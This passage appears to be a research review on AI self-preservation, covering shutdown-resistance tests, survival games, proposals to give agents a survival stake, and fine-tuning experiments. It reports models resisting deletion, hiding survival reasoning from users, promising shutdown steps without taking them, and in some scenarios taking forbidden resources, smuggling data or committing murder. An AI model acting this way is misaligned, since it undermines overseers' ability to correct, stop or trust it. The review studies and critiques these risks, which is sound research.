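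Different models probably need different explanations. Kimi K3's reasoning was mostly about the people who depended on it. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b mentioned its own survival in 45% to 67% of episodes under most conditions, but in only 4% when the stakes were low. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preservation episodes, and it told the person so in only 17 of those 35.

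The safest conclusion is that some models act to protect their own continuation in some of these scenarios, but much of what looks like self-preservation protects the task or other people. Restricting an agent instead of deleting it may help if the agent is protecting itself, while a reliable backup for its work is more likely to help if it is protecting the task.

### Trying to survive and being able to

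*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the ability to stay in operation, which is different from a tendency to resist shutdown. The study put 14 AI agents, each run by a different model, in the same online survival game for seven hours. The agents had to find food, rest, make tools and build shelters, using only the game's documentation.

Eleven of the 14 agents kept their food and energy from running out at least 85% of the time, and every agent that starved recovered by finding food and eating. Many were much worse at preparing for needs they had no warning of. For example, ten agents learned to sow, harvest and cook, but none cooked more than one basic kind of meal.

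These agents were following instructions to play the game, so their success doesn't show that they wanted to survive. Claude Opus 5.5 shared the highest survival score, yet it had one of the lowest rates of self-preservation in SurvAIval. Agents could also recover from starvation in the game, so it wasn't an absorbing state.

Outside a game, an agent needs other resources to keep running. A language model needs computers, electricity and money, and its operator usually controls all three. An agent could therefore resist every shutdown request and still be unable to keep itself running. A more capable agent might not try to keep itself running even if it could.

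## Does a stake in its own survival make an agent safer?

Safety tests such as SurvAIval treat self-preservation as a fault, but some researchers think designers should sometimes build it in, because an agent with something to lose may be easier to trust. Here, an agent has a *stake* in its survival if it can be damaged or die and something in it works to prevent that. Supporters have argued that a stake could lead an agent to care for others, that only mortal systems can hold values, and that survival needs are safer goals because an agent can satisfy them.

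### From maintaining oneself to caring for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues begin with an agent whose sensors, motors and policy are part of the world and can wear out or break. It will eventually die unless it acts, so it needs a drive to maintain itself. They argue that, over long periods, it does this best by maximising its empowerment, meaning how much its actions can affect the future. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, so it has a reason to understand them and to keep the helpful ones in good condition.

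That reason lasts only as long as the others are useful, just as a farmer keeps a herd healthy but still sends it to slaughter. Christov-Moore and colleagues try to get from usefulness to care by arguing that an agent has no sharp boundary. It doesn't fully control even its own body, so it may come to treat anything it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself. The whole argument depends on this step. It also suggests that the agent might not care about an operator who keeps interrupting it, since it is unlikely to find that operator a reliable partner.

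Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested how vulnerable agents treat each other. In their simplest simulation, one agent had all the food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that could do nothing for itself. An agent that learned only to regulate its own energy rarely shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It shared reliably only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own:

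D = D_own + 0.5 D_partner.

The simulation ended for both agents if either went without energy for ten steps, so neglecting its partner shortened the agent's own life. The agent still didn't share, probably because its reward came only from reducing its own drive, so it lost little or no reward when the simulation ended early.

In a later test, both agents could move around a field, and hunger or an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other brought food. Each therefore depended on the other for rescue, but again only the coupled agents helped.

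Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this work as support. It shows that coupling produces helping, but the researchers did the coupling, which is supposed to happen by itself. The same problem applies to another simulation they cite. When an agent's representation included its pet's states, the agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more. But Yoshida and Man's agents were not maximising long-term empowerment, so their failure to help doesn't refute the argument. No experiment has tested whether an agent that maximises long-term empowerment will widen its own boundary without a designer's help.

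Built-in coupling also has limits. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) programmed a small agent by hand so that he could vary the strength of the coupling. In a one-step task, the agent gave its food away only if it weighted its partner's distress at least 0.91 times as heavily as its own. In a longer task, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough if living and moving used little energy. If they used more, the agent never helped at any weight up to 1. This kind of care may therefore fail when help is most needed.

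The agent must also judge its partner's condition correctly. Sanyal's agent stopped helping when he fed it a false signal of the partner's energy. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, agents learned how their own energy affected their expressions, then used this to infer a partner's energy from its expressions. This relied on every agent expressing its condition in the same way, so a robot couldn't learn to recognize human pain by this method.

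Sanyal stresses that the partner's distress enters the agent's own regulation and isn't a separate reward for helping. But someone still has to decide whose distress counts and how much. A designer could add a similar term for people's welfare to an agent with no survival needs, so it isn't clear what vulnerability contributes.

### Values and mortal machines

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, worries instead that an AI might behave as if it shared human values without valuing anything. He argues that living things act by harnessing the random fluctuations of their own matter. Digital computers have to suppress such fluctuations, because a program works only if small disturbances in the transistors don't affect it. The same program can also move to another machine. Kiefer contrasts this with *mortal computation*, in which the software is lost when its hardware fails,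 and concludes that only systems that work this way can have motives or values.

Kiefer considers reward hacking a symptom of what digital agents lack. For example, a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its camera. People take similar shortcuts with drugs. He thinks they can have reasons to refuse, but that an agent that only maximises reward has none.

Kiefer's step from "living things use their noise" to "nothing else can have values" is doubtful. Anyone who thinks values depend on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of, will reject it. Even if Kiefer is right, safe behaviour doesn't follow. He concedes that, on his account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans, and that agreement on particular values also requires things like a shared culture.

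His argument also gives little support to a survival drive. He denies that self-preservation at any cost is the essence of agency, and compares rigidly preserving one's own structure to cancer. A homeostatic robot controlled by a digital computer would fail his test however fragile its body was. No experiment has tested his claim. Researchers could run the same learning agent on digital and thermodynamic hardware and compare how often each hacks its reward, though reward hacking is only the symptom.

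### Goals that an agent can satisfy

An agent that maximises the number of paperclips always gains from making another one. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes giving agents several goals with set points instead, as in homeostatic learning. A simple score is

−Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where xᵢ is the current level of each quantity, xᵢ* is its set point and wᵢ is its importance. If an agent is 10 units short of food and 2 short of water, and both matter equally, one more unit of food raises the score by 19 and one more unit of water by 3. The agent therefore attends to its largest shortfall and doesn't push one goal to an extreme. Once everything is at its set point, it can rest.

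The post argues that a satisfied agent has no strong reason to resist new instructions or shutdown. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a goal can have an upper limit and still never end. An agent can finish making 100 paperclips, but it can never finish keeping a battery charged. The post acknowledges that needs return, and that an agent may want unlimited money or protection against future risks even when its other goals are bounded. A survival goal encourages this kind of accumulation, since a larger reserve nearly always makes survival a little more likely.

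Whether the agent accepts shutdown also depends on how the designer scores the time afterwards. Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 60 and loses 4 points per step in normal operation.

| Scoring of each step after shutdown | Score per step | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing counts | 0 | Shutdown |
| The flat battery still counts | −3,600 | Staying on |
| Same as normal operation | −4 | Neither |

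The robot's goal is bounded in every row. To make the robot indifferent to shutdown, the designer has to give it the same score for being shut down as it would have earned by continuing to run, which is hard to predict in a changing environment.

Changing a set point can cause similar trouble. If an agent is supposed to keep 100 paperclips in stock and its operator plans to ask for 200, 200 is far too many by the agent's current standard. Kiefer points out more generally that an agent would judge any change to its reward function by the function it has now. The post proposes having the agent assume that its set points may change and avoid planning far ahead, but acknowledges that the details still need work and testing. The author has used homeostatic goals in workforce-planning software for 15 years, but that is weak evidence about agents that could resist an operator.

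### Shutdown and correction

An agent with no survival drive may still resist shutdown so that it can finish its task, but that reason disappears once the task is done or someone else can take it over. An agent with a stake in its own survival still has a reason to resist at that point, so its operator can no longer make shutdown acceptable to it just by letting it finish or handing over the task.

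Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist "might resist shutdown or correction". They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They also expect mortal agents to avoid drastic gambles because they have learned that some harm is irreversible. But they describe an agent's own death as infinitely irreversible, so the same caution would give it a reason to avoid permanent shutdown.

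Caring for others might make an agent resist deletion more strongly. In SurvAIval, agents refused to delete themselves far more often when their memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes. An agent that includes its users in what it maintains would have a similar reason to refuse whenever they depended on it.

Selection can produce resistance to shutdown even in agents with no drive to survive. If new agents are copies of those still running, a version that evades half of all shutdown requests will displace one that accepts them all, even though nobody wanted this outcome.

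### A map of the risks

Shkolnikov, whose dish experiments showed selection, lists nine risks of agents that keep a drive and a memory from one task to the next, and states how much evidence his experiments provide for each.

| Risk | What could happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended strategy | A behaviour spreads because it lasts, though the designer wanted another | Demonstrated |
| Change during operation | Continued adaptation replaces a learned behaviour | Demonstrated |
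| Alignment erosion | The agent drops a safety constraint because breaking it helps it persist | Implied |
| Adversarial shaping | An attacker alters what the agent observes or remembers, and so what it later pursues | Not tested |
| Authority overreach | The agent acts beyond what its user allowed | Not tested |
| Loss of attribution | Nobody can trace where an action came from | Not tested |
| Capability amplification | A simple drive gains power through the models and tools it can call | Not tested |
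| Influence of other agents | Agents change what behaviour pays off for one another, which may favour deception | Not tested |
| Incomplete shutdown | Copies keep running after an operator stops one | Not tested |

The demonstrations used controllers with at most twenty parameters, and the change during operation was useful. The same process could remove a behaviour that people want to keep, which makes alignment erosion plausible, but the dish contained no safety constraint to erode.

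One of the untested risks is incomplete shutdown. If an agent has made ten copies of itself and an operator has a 90% chance of finding and stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all is only 35%. Kiefer's mortal machines would largely avoid this problem because their software couldn't be copied to other hardware.

### Keeping authority outside the drive

Shkolnikov's main safeguard separates what an agent is inclined to do from what it is allowed to do. His design has four layers. A drive influences which activities continue, a reasoning model plans how to carry them out, a separate authorisation system controls which actions are allowed, and a record links each action to the agent, the tool and the person who gave permission.

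For example, an office agent with a drive to keep running might try to rent a second server. The authorisation system would check whether the agent's user had allowed that kind of purchase, for how long and up to what cost. The drive would not authorise the agent to widen its own permissions, create passwords, erase records or approve irreversible actions. Credentials and copying would stay under outside control, so that an operator could stop every instance.

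The signals that shape the drive need protection too. An attacker who plants a false memory may influence the agent long after the attack, so blocking the immediate harmful action isn't enough. Shkolnikov argues that a separate drive would at least be easier to inspect than today's arrangements, which spread control over prompts, schedules, memories and retry rules.

He has not built or tested this system. It also works mainly by blocking actions, but an agent can also protect itself by doing nothing. Many agents in SurvAIval promised to take a step that would end or restrict them and then never took it, so a shutdown has to work without the agent's cooperation.

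### Teaching a model that it should continue

Researchers can give a language model something like a stake in its own survival by training it on suitable examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They compared three versions of these answers. A larger model wrote the first version from a description of the principle, then rewrote it for the second to make the reasons for continuing more explicit. The third version replaced those reasons with ordinary practical ones.

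The trained models were then tested in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another model talked with each trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the trained model's self-preservation from 1 to 10. The version with the most explicit reasons scored highest.

In one conversation, a trained model was running a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that it stay available, citing the troubleshooting experience it had built up. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, although the model neither refused nor deceived anyone.

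The experiment shows that a preference for continuing to run can spread from single answers to longer conversations. It is weaker evidence about the effect of giving reasons, because even the answers with ordinary reasons recommended keeping the model running. It also didn't measure whether the trained models treated people better or worse.

De la Fuente and Conmy also studied training in roughly the opposite direction. They repeated fine-tuning by Li and colleagues, who had trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on answers by Claude that expressed a philosophy of impermanence. In scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or smuggle out data, the original model did so in about 40% to 46% of cases. After the repeated fine-tuning, the rate fell to about 2% or 3%, but accuracy on a hard science test fell from 70% to 48%. Mixing in ordinary answers by Qwen itself brought accuracy back to 69%,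 with misbehaviour at 4%.

This is some evidence that caring less about continuing makes a model safer. However, Claude wrote the training answers, so part of the improvement may come from Claude's generally good behaviour rather than the philosophy. Further training on harmless, unrelated examples also removed up to 88% of the improvement in a model that had received only the fine-tuning, and up to 39% in one that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy. Each figure comes from a single run.

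### Survival games

*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2025) tests whether agents that aim to survive still behave ethically. In its text adventure, GPT-4o wrote dangerous situations, each with four possible actions. A separate copy of GPT-4o decided whether each action was fatal and scored its ethics from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love.

Three agents each played 1,500 training scenarios of increasing danger and 300 test scenarios. Two were neural networks that predicted the chance of surviving each action, one trained by simulated evolution and the other by a statistical method called stochastic variational inference. The third was GPT-4o with a memory of lessons from earlier rounds. Ethics scores never counted as reward.

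Waldner and Miikkulainen write that the statistically trained agent turned to unethical behaviour as danger rose. Their own figures don't support this.

| Agent | Correlation between danger and ethics score | Probability of a correlation this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved network | 0.074 | 20% |
| Statistically trained network | 0.030 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 0.117 | 5% |

All three correlations are slightly positive, and even GPT-4o's accounts for only about 1% of the variation in its ethics scores. The statistically trained network tended to survive more often when it chose exploitation or apathy, but that doesn't show that it became less ethical under threat.

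The game also sometimes made ethical behaviour the safer choice. At medium danger, actions that led to survival had an average ethics score of 52, against 42 for fatal ones. At low and high danger, the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of a survival goal on an agent's ethics therefore depends partly on which actions help it survive in its environment. GPT-4o also had an advantage, since copies of the same model wrote the stories and judged the results.

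Other researchers have tested language models under more direct pressure. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave 11 models the option of taking a forbidden resource that humans critically needed. Some stayed ethical, others exploited the resource, and scarcity made many of them behave less ethically. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that faced dismissal if its company kept losing money. It reports that models that behave well under normal conditions may take risky actions under such a threat. The paper links this behaviour to a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with self-preservation, which might help developers detect and reduce the behaviour.

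### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared otherwise identical agents with and without a stake in their own survival to see which harmed people less and accepted correction more readily. All three agents in the Odyssey aimed to survive, and Yoshida and Man's agents had no operator or off switch.

Researchers could run a small version of the test with little effort by adding an off switch to the food-sharing simulation and pressing it while the partner still needs food. If coupling makes agents easier to correct, a coupled agent should leave the switch alone at least as often as an uncoupled one. If it disables the switch more often, coupling has made it harder to stop.
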